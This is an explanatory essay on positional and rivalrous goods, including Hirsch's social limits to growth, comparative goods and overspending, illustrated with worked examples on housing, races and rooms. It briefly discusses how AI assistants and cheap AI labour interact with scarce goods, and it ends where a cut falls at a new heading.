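# Positional and Rivalrous Goods as Limits on Expanding Everyone's Options

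## Basic terms for options, rivalry and rank

A good is rivalrous if one person's use of it makes it unavailable or less useful to others. Loosely, a good is positional if obtaining or enjoying it depends on how a person ranks against others. Common examples are first place in a competition, a top job, a house by the sea and high social status. Economists and philosophers study such goods because they cause competition that uses up resources and seem to limit how far everyone's prospects can improve together.

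That limit matters for freedom because a government, school or machine can help each person in turn gain options without giving the group more options overall. This isn't true of every good. When one more person learns an old song, the people who already sing it lose nothing. But for some goods, each act of help takes from someone else what it gives the recipient, so a thousand such acts can leave the group no better off, even if each one succeeds for its recipient.

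### Option sets

An option set is everything a person could do or obtain in their current position, whether or not they choose it. Economists usually say "opportunity set", which Bervoets defines as all the options available to individuals, from which they choose. Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy list bundles of commodities, political candidates and lawful activities among the possible options. Political philosophy has a similar concept in the economist Amartya Sen's "capability set", which Robeyns explains in *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice* as the combinations of "beings and doings" that a person can really achieve.

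A person can have an option without using it. In Robeyns's example, her sister invites her on a trip and she decides to stay at home, but she still had the option of going. In Sen's example, a person who fasts and a person who starves may eat equally little, but the one who fasts could eat. An observer who recorded only what people did would miss this difference, and would also miss the loss of an unused option. If a stranger had taken the last seat in the sister's car, Robeyns would have spent the same day at home, but without the option of going.

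Options also depend on circumstances outside the person. Robeyns points out that a woman with healthy legs cannot go for a walk if the law forbids her to leave the house without a male relative, or if a hurricane is blowing. Other people can therefore shrink someone's option set without changing that person's abilities. They can also make an option less certain without formally removing it. Robeyns uses the term "robustness" for the probability that a person could carry an option through. In her example, an equally talented man and woman both have the opportunity to succeed in a profession, but bias makes success less likely for the woman.

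The simplest way to measure how much freedom a set of options offers is to count the options. Pattanaik and Xu (2016), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that three plausible-looking axioms together imply exactly this rule, which they themselves describe as naive. People also seem to judge freedom this way. In a cross-cultural survey by Ferreira and co-authors, a large majority of respondents ranked sets by size when asked how much freedom they gave, though the same people used much more varied rules when asked about welfare. The objection to counting is that some options matter more than others. Robeyns cites the philosopher Bernard Williams, who contrasted the ability to choose yet another brand of washing powder with the ability to appear in public without shame. A shop that stocks ten more powders adds ten options by the counting rule, but hardly anyone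 would give up the ability to appear in public without shame to get them.

Counting has another limit that matters more here. As Gravel and colleagues observe, the usual method compares alternative option sets for a single individual. It can therefore show that Sally has more freedom than she had last year, but not whether her gain took options away from Bob.

The same gap appears in recent work on artificial assistants. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) trained assistants to widen the range of outcomes that a user's own actions can reach. A robot might similarly clear heavy objects from a hallway and let the person choose where to walk. Designers want such an assistant because it doesn't need to guess the user's goals, and a wrong guess can do harm. In one of the paper's simulations, an assistant that misjudged where a person was heading sometimes pushed a block onto the person's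 actual destination.

An assistant of this kind works on one person's option set in an environment that other people share. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that repeatedly reserves scarce meeting rooms for a manager. This makes it harder for the rest of the team to coordinate its own work, although nobody designed the assistant to get in their way. The problem comes partly from the good itself, since a room that holds one meeting at ten o'clock cannot hold another at the same time.

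### Rivalry and excludability

Economists sort goods by whether they are rivalrous and whether they are excludable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* entry gives the standard definitions. A good is rivalrous if and only if one person's consumption of it diminishes others' ability to consume it. A grain of rice is rivalrous because Sally cannot eat it if Bob does, but Bruckner's Ninth Symphony is not, because Bob can enjoy it just as much if Sally does too. A good is excludable if there is a way to keep people from using it, and non-excludable otherwise. A field is excludable because its owner can keep people off it. If Bob pays for a streetlight outside his house, however, he cannot stop his neighbour Sally from seeing by it, so its light is non-excludable.

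The economist Paul Samuelson defined public goods by the absence of rivalry in 1954, and Richard Musgrave added excludability in 1959. Together, the two properties divide goods into four kinds, depending on whether a good is rivalrous and whether it is excludable.

| Kind of good | Rivalrous? | Excludable? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private good | Yes | Yes | A meal |
| Common-pool good | Yes | No | A stock of fish in the sea |
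| Club good | No | Yes | A film in a cinema |
| Public good | No | No | National defence |

Each fishing boat leaves fewer fish for the next, and it is hard to keep boats away. A cinema can turn people away, but while seats remain, one more viewer normally takes nothing away from the others. An army that protects Bob protects Sally equally and cannot exclude her.

Rivalry makes one person's gain another person's loss. Two people can't eat the same grain of rice, and no change of rule would let them. Exclusion also narrows option sets, but it does so through rules. When a half-empty cinema refuses someone without a ticket, that person misses the film because of the owner's rule, not because the people inside have taken anything from them. Changing the rule could let everyone in.

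Goods can move between the four kinds. A film in a cinema becomes rivalrous for Bob if Sally sits in front of him and blocks his view, or if he dislikes sharing a cinema with anybody. A road can carry extra cars without loss until it is congested. Radio was once open to anyone with a receiver, but digital technology later made it possible to exclude people who do not pay. Law matters as much as technology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a fence mostly signals that the owner wants to keep others out, and that the land is private because the legal system enforces the owner's right to it. An invention can also be non-rivalrous as an idea but rivalrous as a machine, since any number of engineers can use the idea of a steam engine at once, while a particular engine pumps water from one mine at a time.

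Rivalry therefore depends on both the good and its setting, and is often a matter of degree. Calling a good rival also doesn't settle whether anyone can make more of it, which matters a great deal in practice.

### A loaf, a plot and a race

A loaf of bread is rivalrous because if Sally eats it, Bob can't. But the baker can bake another, and if people want more bread than the town's ovens can produce, someone can build another oven. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, explains why this kind of scarcity is comparatively mild. Every economic good is scarce in the sense that people want more of it than there is. For goods like bread, though, the shortage depends on how much producers can currently make, and better methods raise the supply over time. Getting bread to everyone is a practical problem, sometimes a very hard one, but nothing about bread itself makes it impossible.

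A plot on the seafront is rivalrous too, but nobody can make more seafront. Tyssedal takes a similar example, the foreshore that gives access to the sea, from the economist Fred Hirsch, whose theory of growth centred on goods in fixed supply. If a bank lends Sally the money to outbid Bob, she gains the plot and he loses it. If the bank lends to both, they bid against each other for the same land. General prosperity does not help either, because it raises every bidder's budget without lengthening the shore. The limit depends on what substitutes people will accept. If Bob had been equally happy beside one of a hundred empty lakes, the shortage of seafront would hardly have mattered to him.

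People value the plot for the sea. Sally would still enjoy her morning swim, probably more, if she were the only person on the coast. First place in a race, by contrast, exists only if somebody else is behind. The top places in any ranking are, in a phrase of the economist Robert Frank's that Tyssedal quotes, "fixed inescapably by the laws of simple arithmetic", rather than by geography or a shortage of materials. An organiser can hand out more medals or hold more races, but each race can have only one winner unless two runners tie.

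Suppose eight equally good runners enter a race that cannot end in a tie. Each has a 12.5 per cent chance of winning. A coach then trains one of them and doubles her chance to 25 per cent. The eight chances always add up to 100 per cent, however good the coaching, so the other seven runners must share the remaining 75 per cent, or about 10.7 per cent each. They are as fast as before and still free to enter, but the option of winning has become less robust for each of them. If the coach then trains the other seven equally well, all eight return to 12.5 per cent.

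All eight runners now run faster, so the coaching may still have been worthwhile if they care about their times or their health. Everyone can improve in these ways, but they can't all move up in rank, so whether helping everyone succeeds depends on how much the runners care about each. Much disagreement about positional goods is similarly about how much of the value of a house, a suit or a degree lies in the thing itself and how much in being ahead of others.

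### Zero-sum, negative-sum and positive-sum

Economists and game theorists classify a change by adding up the gains and losses of everyone involved, each measured against what that person would otherwise have had. The change is zero-sum if the total is zero, negative-sum if it is below zero, and positive-sum if it is above zero.

Suppose Bob and Sally run a race for a prize worth 100, and Bob would ordinarily win. If Sally overtakes him, she gains 100 and he loses 100. Now suppose instead that each pays 30 for coaching beforehand and Bob still wins. Bob ends with 70 instead of 100, Sally loses 30, and together they are 60 worse off. Neither was foolish to pay, because paying 30 to secure 100 looks like a good bargain to each, and a runner who declines coaching while the other accepts it may lose the race.

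The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of a positive sum. Bob and Sally are considering a radio station that costs 150 and is worth 100 to each of them. If they split the cost, each pays 75, for a net gain of 25.

| What happens | Change for Bob | Change for Sally | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sally overtakes Bob in the race | −100 | +100 | 0 |
| Both pay for coaching, and Bob wins as before | −30 | −30 | −60 |
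| They share the cost of the radio station | +25 | +25 | +50 |
| Bob pays for the whole station | −50 | +100 | +50 |

The last line of the table shows that a positive total does not mean everyone gains. The sum is 50, the same as when they share the cost, yet Bob loses. The example also shows how two people can miss a gain that is open to both. Whatever Sally does, Bob does better by keeping his money. If she contributes, he gains 100 by keeping it and 25 by contributing. If she does not, he gains nothing by keeping it and loses 50 by contributing. Sally faces the same payoffs, and if both choose accordingly, nobody builds the station.

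Writers on positional goods, including Hirsch, often describe the competition for them as zero-sum. Tyssedal accepts this as a rough description but makes two corrections. First, the competition is strictly zero-sum only where supply is absolutely fixed, and the supply of many positional goods is merely close to fixed. For example, a builder can add a few houses to a pleasant suburb without spoiling it, and the newcomers then take nothing from anyone. Second, competitors usually spend effort, time and money on the contest, for instance on coaching, which makes the total negative.

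Whether a transfer is zero-sum also depends on what is counted. Suppose a seafront plot passes from Bob, who rarely visits and values it at 40, to Sally, who swims every day and values it at 100. The transfer is zero-sum in options, because Sally gains the use of the plot and Bob loses it. But it creates a gain of 60 in value, and if Sally pays Bob 70, they each come out 30 ahead. Transfers can therefore be worthwhile even when the number of plots is fixed, though no series of transfers can give everyone a plot.

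### Three meanings of "positional good"

Hirsch coined the term "positional good" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) without defining it crisply, and later writers put it to different uses. Tyssedal separates three senses and suggests a plain name for each:

- A **fixed-supply good**, in Hirsch's sense, is a scarce good whose supply cannot grow much without loss of quality, at least for some time.
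- A **comparative good**, in Frank's sense, is a good whose value depends heavily on how it compares with others of its kind.
- A **place-value good**, in the sense of the philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift, is a good whose worth to its holder depends on the holder's place in its distribution.

A seafront plot is a fixed-supply good even if its owner never thinks about the neighbours. A smart suit is a comparative good, although tailors can sew as many suits as people will buy. A degree that helps its holder beat other applicants to a job is a place-value good. These senses of "positional" overlap in first place in a ranking, which is both fixed in supply and comparative. A loaf of bread is rivalrous but would not normally count as positional in any of these senses.

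Confusing the senses of "positional good" leads to mistakes. Health is a place-value good to some extent, because healthier applicants have an edge when competing for jobs. Yet Tyssedal points to evidence that people's spending on health follows the pattern typical of non-comparative goods. A researcher who read that "positional goods" attract wasteful spending might conclude that people must overspend on health to keep ahead of their neighbours, but the finding is about comparative goods, and health does not behave like one.

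## Goods in fixed supply and Hirsch's social limits to growth

Hirsch developed the idea of fixed-supply goods to explain why economic growth disappoints people. According to the memorial page *Note Biografiche*, he had been financial editor of *The Economist* and an adviser at the International Monetary Fund before he wrote *Social Limits to Growth*. In those years a group of experts called the Club of Rome was warning that the world would run short of raw materials. Hirsch argued that even if materials never ran out, growth would fail to deliver much of what people expected from it, because people who have enough food, clothing and shelter start to want things that growth cannot produce more of.

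Tyssedal lists three puzzles that Hirsch hoped to solve in this way. People stay attached to growth although its results disappoint them. They quarrel over how to divide wealth although growth is supposed to make everyone richer. Societies that prize individual freedom provide more and more things collectively.

### The material and the positional economy

Hirsch divided the economy into two parts. The material economy covers everything whose output per hour of work can keep rising, such as food, clothes and television sets, and services that machines can take over without customers noticing a drop in quality. The positional economy covers goods, services, jobs and social relationships that are scarce in some absolute or socially imposed sense, or that get worse as more people use them. The positional economy does not grow along with the material economy.

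Hirsch took part of this from the economist Roy Harrod, who asked in a short 1958 essay whether growth would one day leave everybody satisfied, and thought it would not. Harrod separated democratic wealth, which everyone can have, from oligarchic wealth, which only a minority can ever enjoy. His examples of oligarchic wealth were a home in the choicest part of New York, a fine old masterpiece, and a mansion or private park that needs a large staff.

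The mansion is an odd item on that list because builders could put up a great many, but the supply of staff would limit how many households could live in one. Suppose each household has two working adults and each mansion needs ten servants. At most one household in six could then live in a mansion, and every adult in the other five would have to work as a servant. Such a society could not give every household a full staff, however rich it became, unless something other than people did the work.

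Hirsch treated Harrod's distinction and his own as the same, but Tyssedal points out that they differ in some cases. Producers may keep getting better at making something without ever making enough for everyone. Conversely, a congested road belongs to Hirsch's positional economy today, but it isn't oligarchic wealth, because a second road might eventually let everyone drive without congestion. Harrod asked whether everyone could ever have a certain option, while Hirsch mostly asked whether the option spreads as people get richer.

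### Three sources of scarcity

Some goods are physically scarce. Hirsch's examples are natural landscapes and Old Master paintings. The supply of Rembrandts is fixed, and even a perfect copy doesn't add to it, because collectors want the ones he painted himself.

Other goods are scarce because people enjoy their scarcity, a condition Hirsch called direct social scarcity. The usual examples are status symbols and the satisfaction of standing above other people. Manufacturers could make more of a status symbol, but each extra one would make it a poorer symbol. Hirsch attributed direct social scarcity to motives such as envy, emulation and pride.

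Hirsch called the remaining kind incidental social scarcity, in which people want the good for its own sake but other users interfere with their enjoyment of it. Traffic is the clearest example. Another is the "undiscovered" tourist destination, which may be as beautiful as ever after the crowds arrive but is no longer what the visitors were looking for. Hirsch also included leadership, because he thought sharing the lead is less enjoyable than having it alone. Similarly, Drissen argues in *A Losing Game* that a team could divide a leader's tasks among its members, but that this would remove much of what made the post desirable.

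Of the two kinds of social scarcity, one arises because people value exclusivity itself and the other because of crowding. If a club issues a thousand extra memberships, it loses its appeal for those who joined because it was exclusive, even if the new members never turn up. A thousand extra permits for a quiet beach, by contrast, do no harm until people use them.

Goods are often scarce for more than one of these reasons. An Old Master makes a good status symbol because nobody can produce another, and a change of fashion can create a shortage of old objects that nobody wanted before. But only direct social scarcity requires anyone to care about rank. Persuading people to stop comparing themselves with their neighbours would not end the competition for the quiet beach, because people who felt no envy or pride would still want to use it. Adam Smith had mocked the chase after "baubles and trinkets",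 but Hirsch thought the modern problem was the chase after "scarcities desired in their own right".

### What counts as fixed

Tyssedal's reconstruction of Hirsch's concept covers all three sources because of its qualifications. The good must be scarce, which excludes seawater, because it is finite but plentiful, and most land, because it is scarce only in certain places. Supply may grow a little, so the pleasant suburb still counts. The limit may apply only to growth without loss of quality, so the tourist beach counts, because a tour operator can always send more people there but can't keep it empty for them. The limit need hold only for some time, so the concept includes the jammed road and natural landscapes, which people can partly restore by returning farmland to the wild.

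The definition also assumes that people have no good substitute. Hirsch was inconsistent about how strict the limit on supply had to be. Early in the book he requires only that supply respond weakly to price and that substitutes be poor, but elsewhere he calls the positional economy "stationary". Tyssedal prefers the looser version because it fits more of Hirsch's examples, and the philosopher Joseph Heath uses nearly the same definition.

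These goods are called "positional" because getting one depends on a person's position in the distribution of something else, usually money or qualifications. If three attractive jobs are open, they go to the three best-qualified applicants, however good the fourth may be. If two homes are for sale in a sought-after street, they go to the two highest bidders. Drissen quotes the economist Robin Matthews, who defined positional goods in a review of Hirsch's book as those to which access depends on income relative to other people's.

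### Crowding, auction and longer screening

Hirsch described three things that can happen when too many people want a good of this kind. If nothing restricts access, they crowd in and spoil it. If access goes to whoever pays most, they bid up the price. If access goes to whoever is best qualified, they spend longer qualifying.

Hirsch's main example of crowding is the suburb. Families move there to be close to both the city and the countryside. Then more families come, the streets fill up, and a newer suburb further out cuts the first one off from the countryside.

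A made-up example shows why sensible people let this happen. Suppose life in the city is worth 50 points to every household. An empty suburb would be worth 100, but each household that moves in lowers its value by half a point for everyone there. When 50 households have moved, the suburb is worth 75 points to each of them, 25 more than the city, for a total gain of 1,250, the highest possible. The 51st household would still gain 24.5 points by moving, but its arrival would take half a point from each of the 50 already there, or 25 altogether. Neither it nor the households that follow have a reason to count the losses they impose on others, so they keep coming. Once 100 households live in the suburb, it is worth 50 points to each, the same as the city, and the whole gain has disappeared.

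Hirsch called this a "tyranny of small decisions". Each move makes sense to the household making it, but together the moves produce a result that nobody would have chosen and that coordination could have prevented. The outcome in his suburbs is worse than in the invented one because the moves also damage the city. In *The Failure of Individualism*, a review of Hirsch's book, Bakunin (1977) describes how the city loses the taxes of better-off families when they leave. Their new streets are also too spread out to support good public transport, so everyone there depends on a car.

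Leisure land in the countryside is Hirsch's example of an auction. Property rights and zoning rules limit the number of cottages, so the cottages stay pleasant and go to the people with the most money. The auction avoids crowding, and the payment itself isn't wasted because the seller receives all of it. The waste occurs in what Hirsch called "the rat race at the societal level", when people give up rest or time with their families to earn enough to outbid each other.

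The waste is easiest to see with leadership jobs. As more people compete for a fixed number of posts, employers ask for more education, and applicants spend extra years and money to get jobs that once required less schooling. If ten candidates for one post each study for two more years, they spend twenty years in total and there is still only one post. Some of that study may be useful in itself. Looking back at the book after 25 years, Hirsch's son Donald Hirsch argued that a broadly educated workforce can make a whole economy more productive.

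### When every income doubles

A small housing market shows what growth does to a good in fixed supply. Five households want to live by a park where two homes are for rent. Each will pay up to a quarter of its income. The rent settles just above the third-highest bid, which is enough to keep that household out. Then every income doubles, while the prices of other goods stay the same.

| Household | Income before | Highest bid before | Income after | Highest bid after | Lives by the park? |
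|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 100,000 | 25,000 | 200,000 | 50,000 | Before and after |
| Brown | 80,000 | 20,000 | 160,000 | 40,000 | Before and after |
| Clark | 60,000 | 15,000 | 120,000 | 30,000 | Neither |
| Davis | 50,000 | 12,500 | 100,000 | 25,000 | Neither |
| Evans | 40,000 | 10,000 | 80,000 | 20,000 | Neither |

Before the change, the Adamses and the Browns each pay a little over 15,000 a year. Afterwards they each pay a little over 30,000 for the same two homes. The Clarks now earn more than the Adamses used to, and their bid of 30,000 would have beaten every bid before the change, but they are still outbid. They would have been wrong to expect that earning as much as the Adamses once did would let them live by the park.

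This is the disappointment Hirsch had in mind. Bakunin describes the older hope as a marching column, in which the rich are the first to get what everyone behind them will enjoy later. This holds for television sets but not for the park, where the people in front keep their places and those behind can get in only by pushing someone out. Hirsch thought that once people realise this, they turn from growth to arguing over shares, and "Smithian harmony" gives way to "Hobbesian strife".

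The example also shows the limits of that claim. The Clarks have failed to get a home by the park, but they have twice as much to spend on everything else, so growth has still helped them in many ways. How disappointed they are depends on how much of what they still want is also in fixed supply. Hirsch thought this share rises as people get richer, which is plausible, but we can't work out how large it is from the logic of fixed supply alone.

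Now suppose the Clarks work 40 per cent longer hours. Their income rises to 168,000 and their highest bid to 42,000, which beats the Browns. If the Browns do nothing, they lose their home, which is an example of a positional externality, a loss that one person causes others by moving ahead of them. If the Browns respond by working 10 per cent longer, they can bid 44,000 and keep the home. The rent has then risen to a little over 42,000, even for the Adamses, who changed nothing. Both the Clarks and the Browns now work more, and the Clarks still don't live by the park. Hirsch compared such contests to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and no one sees better. The Clarks do have extra money to spend elsewhere, but they had preferred their free time to that money until they saw a chance of getting the home.

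Hirsch defined positional competition as a zero-sum game in which "what winners win, losers lose". Tyssedal points out that this is only roughly true when supply is nearly fixed. In the example, if someone builds a third home by the park without spoiling it, the Clarks move in without displacing another household. The rent falls to a little over 25,000, just above what the Davises will pay, so the landlords of the first two homes lose income.

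Drissen wants to replace "zero-sum" with "win-lose", meaning that one side can gain only if another loses, though perhaps by a different amount. She is mainly concerned with the place-value sense of "positional", and her term fits the struggle between the Clarks and the Browns well, since one family might care about the park much more than the other. When supply is nearly fixed, though, even "win-lose" is a little too strong, because somebody occasionally builds a third home after a long period of pure competition.

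### Is the competition useful?

Hirsch considered all this wasteful. In *Economic Growth. Part II. Irreducible Inequality*, Nye accepts most of Hirsch's description but thinks the result is good. As others get richer, the wealthiest must pay more for locations they would have obtained anyway, which Nye calls "a curious sort of natural taxation". To stay ahead, the wealthiest must also work harder and invest productively, which benefits everybody else.

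In the housing example, growth has doubled the Adamses' rent without improving their home. But the extra rent goes to the landlord, not to the public as a tax would. If the landlord is as rich as the Adamses, no money has moved from the rich to anyone else. If the Adamses own their home, they pay no rent, and growth makes them richer by raising the home's price. The auction alone does not make Nye's comparison accurate, but a government could do so by taxing the value of the land.

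Nye's argument is stronger for work. When the Clarks work longer hours, somebody gets what they produce, and the economy grows. The defence therefore works best where people compete by making things that others want. It is a much weaker answer to longer screening, where the extra effort may be years of study that teach little of use in the job, and no answer to crowding, where people pay nothing and produce nothing by moving in.

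Nye also explains why narrowing the income gap would not solve the problem. If a hundred Picassos go to the hundred highest bidders, the 101st-highest bidder gets none, whether outbid by a million dollars or one dollar. Greater equality can change the price of a fixed-supply good and may change who gets it, but it does not increase the number of people who can have it.

Hirsch wanted to change how people compete by lowering the pay for top jobs, so that mainly people who liked the work would apply, and by offering leisure, education and medical care outside the market, so that people would need less money to get them. Bakunin found these proposals the weakest part of the book. They require the well-off to give up their advantages willingly, although Hirsch had argued at length that self-interested people leave cooperation to others. People might also start competing in other ways. Nye notes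 that incomes in the Soviet Union were fairly equal, but political connections determined what people could buy and where they could shop.

Donald Hirsch considered a way round this for roads. The government could give every Londoner a voucher for the same amount of road space and let people sell what they did not want. Nobody would need connections to get a share. He expected poorer people to sell more of their vouchers, because they had more pressing uses for the money, and he said he did not know whether this mattered. People who sold would lose some use of the road in exchange for options they preferred, whereas someone who is outbid gets nothing in return.

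### Are there really so many positional goods?

A different objection is that Hirsch treated some goods as fixed in supply when they are not. In *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, the writer Timothy B. Lee calls Hirsch's definition of positional goods far too broad. Harvard has only so many places, but there is no limit on the number of degrees in general. There can be only 500 chief executives of Fortune 500 companies, and high barriers keep down the number of doctors, but most good jobs are not limited in these ways. People found new companies, existing companies create new posts, and employers in many skilled trades are constantly looking for more staff.

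Lee and Hirsch disagree less about degrees than it seems. On Tyssedal's reading, the scarce good in Hirsch's account of education is mainly the superior job, and the ordinary degree is a means of competing for it. The objection to Hirsch is stronger for jobs. If employers create more skilled work when there are more skilled people, one applicant's success need not leave another worse off, at least after some delay. Whether a type of job is in fixed supply therefore depends on whether employers create more of it, which they can do for plumbers but not for heads of government.

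Lee also argues that people can nearly always opt out of competing for such goods, since someone who cannot afford Manhattan can live a fulfilling life in Minneapolis or Omaha, and nobody's happiness depends on owning a Rembrandt. Hirsch's theory requires that people lack good substitutes, so it does not apply wherever Lee is right that they have them.

He is surely right about the Rembrandt, but location is a harder case. Nye, who gives status no more weight than Lee does, points out that the best locations have practical benefits, such as access to centres of commerce and finance, which become more valuable as the population and economy grow. Omaha is a good substitute for Manhattan for a novelist, but a poor one for someone whose employer insists on a Manhattan office.

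Opting out can also become harder as others join in. Donald Hirsch observed that once most households in a crowded city have two earners, a woman may have little choice but to work just to meet basic material aspirations. Even if she doesn't want to compete with anyone, she has to pay prices that other households' double incomes have helped to set. People can't opt out of needing some scarce goods at all. Philip Hirsch, another of the economist's sons, gives the example of fresh water, which is finite and has no substitute. He cites a South African law that protects a minimum amount of water in each river basin for basic human needs, as well as a reserve for nature.

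Philip Hirsch also questions whether the theory applies only to rich societies. He had worked for some twenty years in rural Southeast Asia, where he saw costly golf club memberships and bribes for places at prestigious schools spread with the new middle class. But he also thought that competition through education had a longer history in East and Southeast Asia than in Europe or North America, which suggests that culture matters as well as income. This is hard to reconcile with Fred Hirsch's account, in which people turn to positional goods once their material needs are met.

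### Scarce by nature or by rule

The question of expanding supply matters most for housing. Nye gives three reasons why house prices rise. Inflation raises nominal prices even when real prices are steady or falling. The average American home is also larger and better equipped than it used to be. The third reason is the shortage of good locations, and only this is a fixed-supply problem in Hirsch's sense. The essay *Predatory precarity* goes further and claims that, to a first approximation, we can build as much great housing as we want. It asserts this without measuring it, but the claim is consistent with Nye's if it refers to houses and his refers to locations.

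The amount of riverside land is fixed, but the number of homes on it depends on how densely people build. A builder can put ten storeys where there were two. Comparing the price of a flat with the cost of adding one more helps show whether the location itself or something else is limiting supply. Suppose flats in a district sell for 600,000, and adding a storey to a new building costs 250,000 per flat. The extra storey needs no extra land, so a shortage of land cannot explain why builders don't add it. If the gap lasts for years, something else is stopping them, probably a legal limit on height or density. If the gap is small, builders are already adding about as many flats as buyers will pay for, and the location itself remains scarce.

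Even a large gap does not prove that the rule is bad. Height limits protect light and views, and zoning can prevent the crowding that ruined the invented suburb. A limit of 50 households there would have protected the suburb's quality and preserved the whole gain of 1,250 points. But if the first 20 households wrote the rule, they would want to set the limit at 20, because the suburb is worth 90 points to each of them at that size. The total gain would then be only 800. Raising the limit to 50 would take 15 points from each of the original 20 households, or 300 altogether, and give 25 points to each of 30 newcomers, or 750. The stricter limit therefore benefits only the households that arrived first, and they gain less than the newcomers lose.

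Good locations are therefore scarce in both ways, in proportions that vary by place. The supply of sea views is almost fixed by nature. How many people can live near the centre of a city depends partly on height limits and partly on transport, since a fast railway puts more homes within half an hour of the centre. Physical limits still apply, but people often reach the legal limits first, and a council can change those.

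### What cheap AI labour could loosen

If AI systems make labour cheap, they should first ease the shortages caused by scarce labour. Harrod's mansion is the clearest case, because the limit of one household in six disappears if machines do the work of the ten servants. Software with capable robots might be enough for this, but software alone would not, since it can't dust the shelves or mow the lawn. The same applies to Nye's examples of servants, hand-carved furniture and stained glass, which become more expensive as growth raises wages. A craft may also lose so many workers that the knowledge dies out. Machines that learned the craft could reverse this, at least for customers who don't care who made the window.

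Some buyers care who provides a good or service. Nye remarks that some people measure their success by their command over other people. A robot butler is no substitute for a human one to them, and a human butler might become a better status symbol if robots did most housework.

Education divides in a similar way. Donald Hirsch recalled that when the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) announced that it would put all its course materials online for free, it emphasised that this was not the same as an MIT education. An AI tutor can also answer a student's questions and correct her mistakes, so it could give good teaching to far more people. But places at MIT would stay scarce as long as employers and students value the selection, the classmates and the name.

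Whether cheap labour lowers the price of housing depends on what limits supply. If the law allows only one house on a plot, and several families would each pay up to 600,000 for a finished home there, they will bid the plot up to 350,000 when building costs 250,000. If cheap labour halves the building cost to 125,000, they will bid the plot up to 475,000. The winner still pays 600,000 in total, and the landowner gets the whole saving. Where the law lets builders keep adding homes, competition among them passes more of the saving on to buyers. Density rules therefore matter more when labour is cheap, because strict rules turn lower building costs into higher land prices.

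Cheap labour does little to increase the supply of Rembrandts, seafronts or top posts in organisations. An AI system might do most of a chief executive's work, but a company would still have only one person in charge. Cheap labour may even increase competition for such things, because households that spend very little on food, clothes and lessons have more money left to bid for a home by the park. Nye imagines the extreme case, "a world where all goods are free but one", and expects that people there would think a great deal about who could get the one that wasn't free.

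## Status and other goods valued by comparison

The Clarks and the Browns wanted the same home because of the park beside it. The shortage of homes made them rivals, whether or not either family cared how the other lived. Frank starts instead from the fact that people often judge what they have by what others have. This can make them compete even for goods that factories can make in any quantity.

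Tyssedal notes that Frank deliberately did not specify how much a good's value must depend on comparison for it to count as a comparative good, because people often value a good both for what it does and for how it compares. A house keeps out the rain however big the neighbours' houses are, but whether it feels big enough depends on the houses its owner is used to seeing.

### Headphones, seashores and linen shirts

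A pair of headphones can be a comparative good. In Tyssedal's example, the owner is happy with her headphones until she tries a newer and better pair. Her old pair then sounds worse to her and she enjoys her music less, although it works as well as before. The comparison causes this loss, even though her headphones haven't fallen in rank. They could have been the fourth best in her office for years without bothering her, as long as she never tried the three better pairs.

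Sally's morning swim needs no such comparison. The seashore is in fixed supply without being a comparative good, and headphones are the reverse.

The American economist Thorstein Veblen had described a narrower kind of comparison in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899). He argued that people win honour by displaying wealth, through visible idleness or visible spending, and he called the latter "conspicuous consumption". Buying a diamond ring, for example, shows other people what the buyer can afford. Headphones used alone at home do not, but their owner may still enjoy them less after hearing a better pair. A good school can give a child an advantage over others whether or not anyone is impressed. Tyssedal therefore treats Veblen's status goods as a large subclass of Frank's comparative goods.

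If people bought comparative goods only to impress others, they could end the competition by agreeing to hide what they buy. Hiding purchases would defeat the purpose of buying a diamond, but people would still compete for places at better schools because they want those places for more than impressing others.

People sometimes need to display certain goods to gain others' respect, so buying them isn't always vain or wasteful. Cass (2023), in *Positional Goods and Social Equality*, recalls Adam Smith's remark that the Greeks and Romans lived comfortably without linen, while a day-labourer in Smith's Europe would have been ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. Today a person may need a smartphone, a credit card and an address to be taken seriously. Cass also cites a case, discussed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in which an African American woman went to a welfare office on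 behalf of a neighbour. Officials had turned the neighbour away, but after the woman came they restored the payments for the neighbour's granddaughter, apparently because of the woman's designer clothes.

### Why everyone overspends

A simple formula separates the two sources of a comparative good's value:

u = v(c) + w(c − c̄)

For housing, u is what a household gets from its home, c is the number of rooms in the home, and c̄ is the average number in the town. The function v gives the value of the rooms themselves, and w gives the pleasure of having more rooms than average or the discomfort of having fewer.

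Suppose a town has 1,000 households, and three rooms give each household 55 points of comfort, while a fourth adds 8. Each room takes up 10 points of free time, because someone has to work longer to pay for it. Through comparison, a household also gains 4 points for each room it has above the town average and loses 4 for each room below it. With so many households, a single one hardly changes the average.

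| | Everyone else has three rooms | Everyone else has four rooms |
|---|---|---|
| A household with three rooms ends up with | 25 | 21 |
| A household with four rooms ends up with | 27 | 23 |

A household gains 2 points by adding the fourth room, whatever the others do. But if all of them add it, they end up with 23 points each instead of the 25 they would have had if all had stayed with three rooms, because each has given up 10 points for a room worth 8 and none is ahead of the others.

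Each household overlooks the positional externality it causes. One extra room raises the town's average by a thousandth of a room, which takes only 0.004 points from each household. Over 1,000 households, this adds up to 4 points, as much as the builder gains from the comparison. A household keeps buying until v′(c) + w′(0) equals the price, where v′ is the value of a little more house and w′ is the value of a little more house relative to the average. The town would do best if each household stopped where v′(c) alone equals the price. Since v′ falls as houses grow, each household buys too much.

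The comparative part of the good is zero-sum here because differences from an average always add up to zero and w is a straight line. If having one room fewer than average hurts people more than having one room more helps them, the comparative part adds up to less than zero whenever houses differ in size.

Overspending also requires people to compare some things more than others. Suppose households compared their free time as much as their houses, so that the extra work for a fourth room took away another 4 points by leaving the family with less leisure than its neighbours. The room would then add 12 points and take away 14, so nobody would build it. People give up too much of the goods they compare least, which might be rest, savings or safety at work. This is why Frank favours taxes on consumption. The right size for such a tax depends on w, which can't be found by reasoning alone.

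### What studies of relative income found

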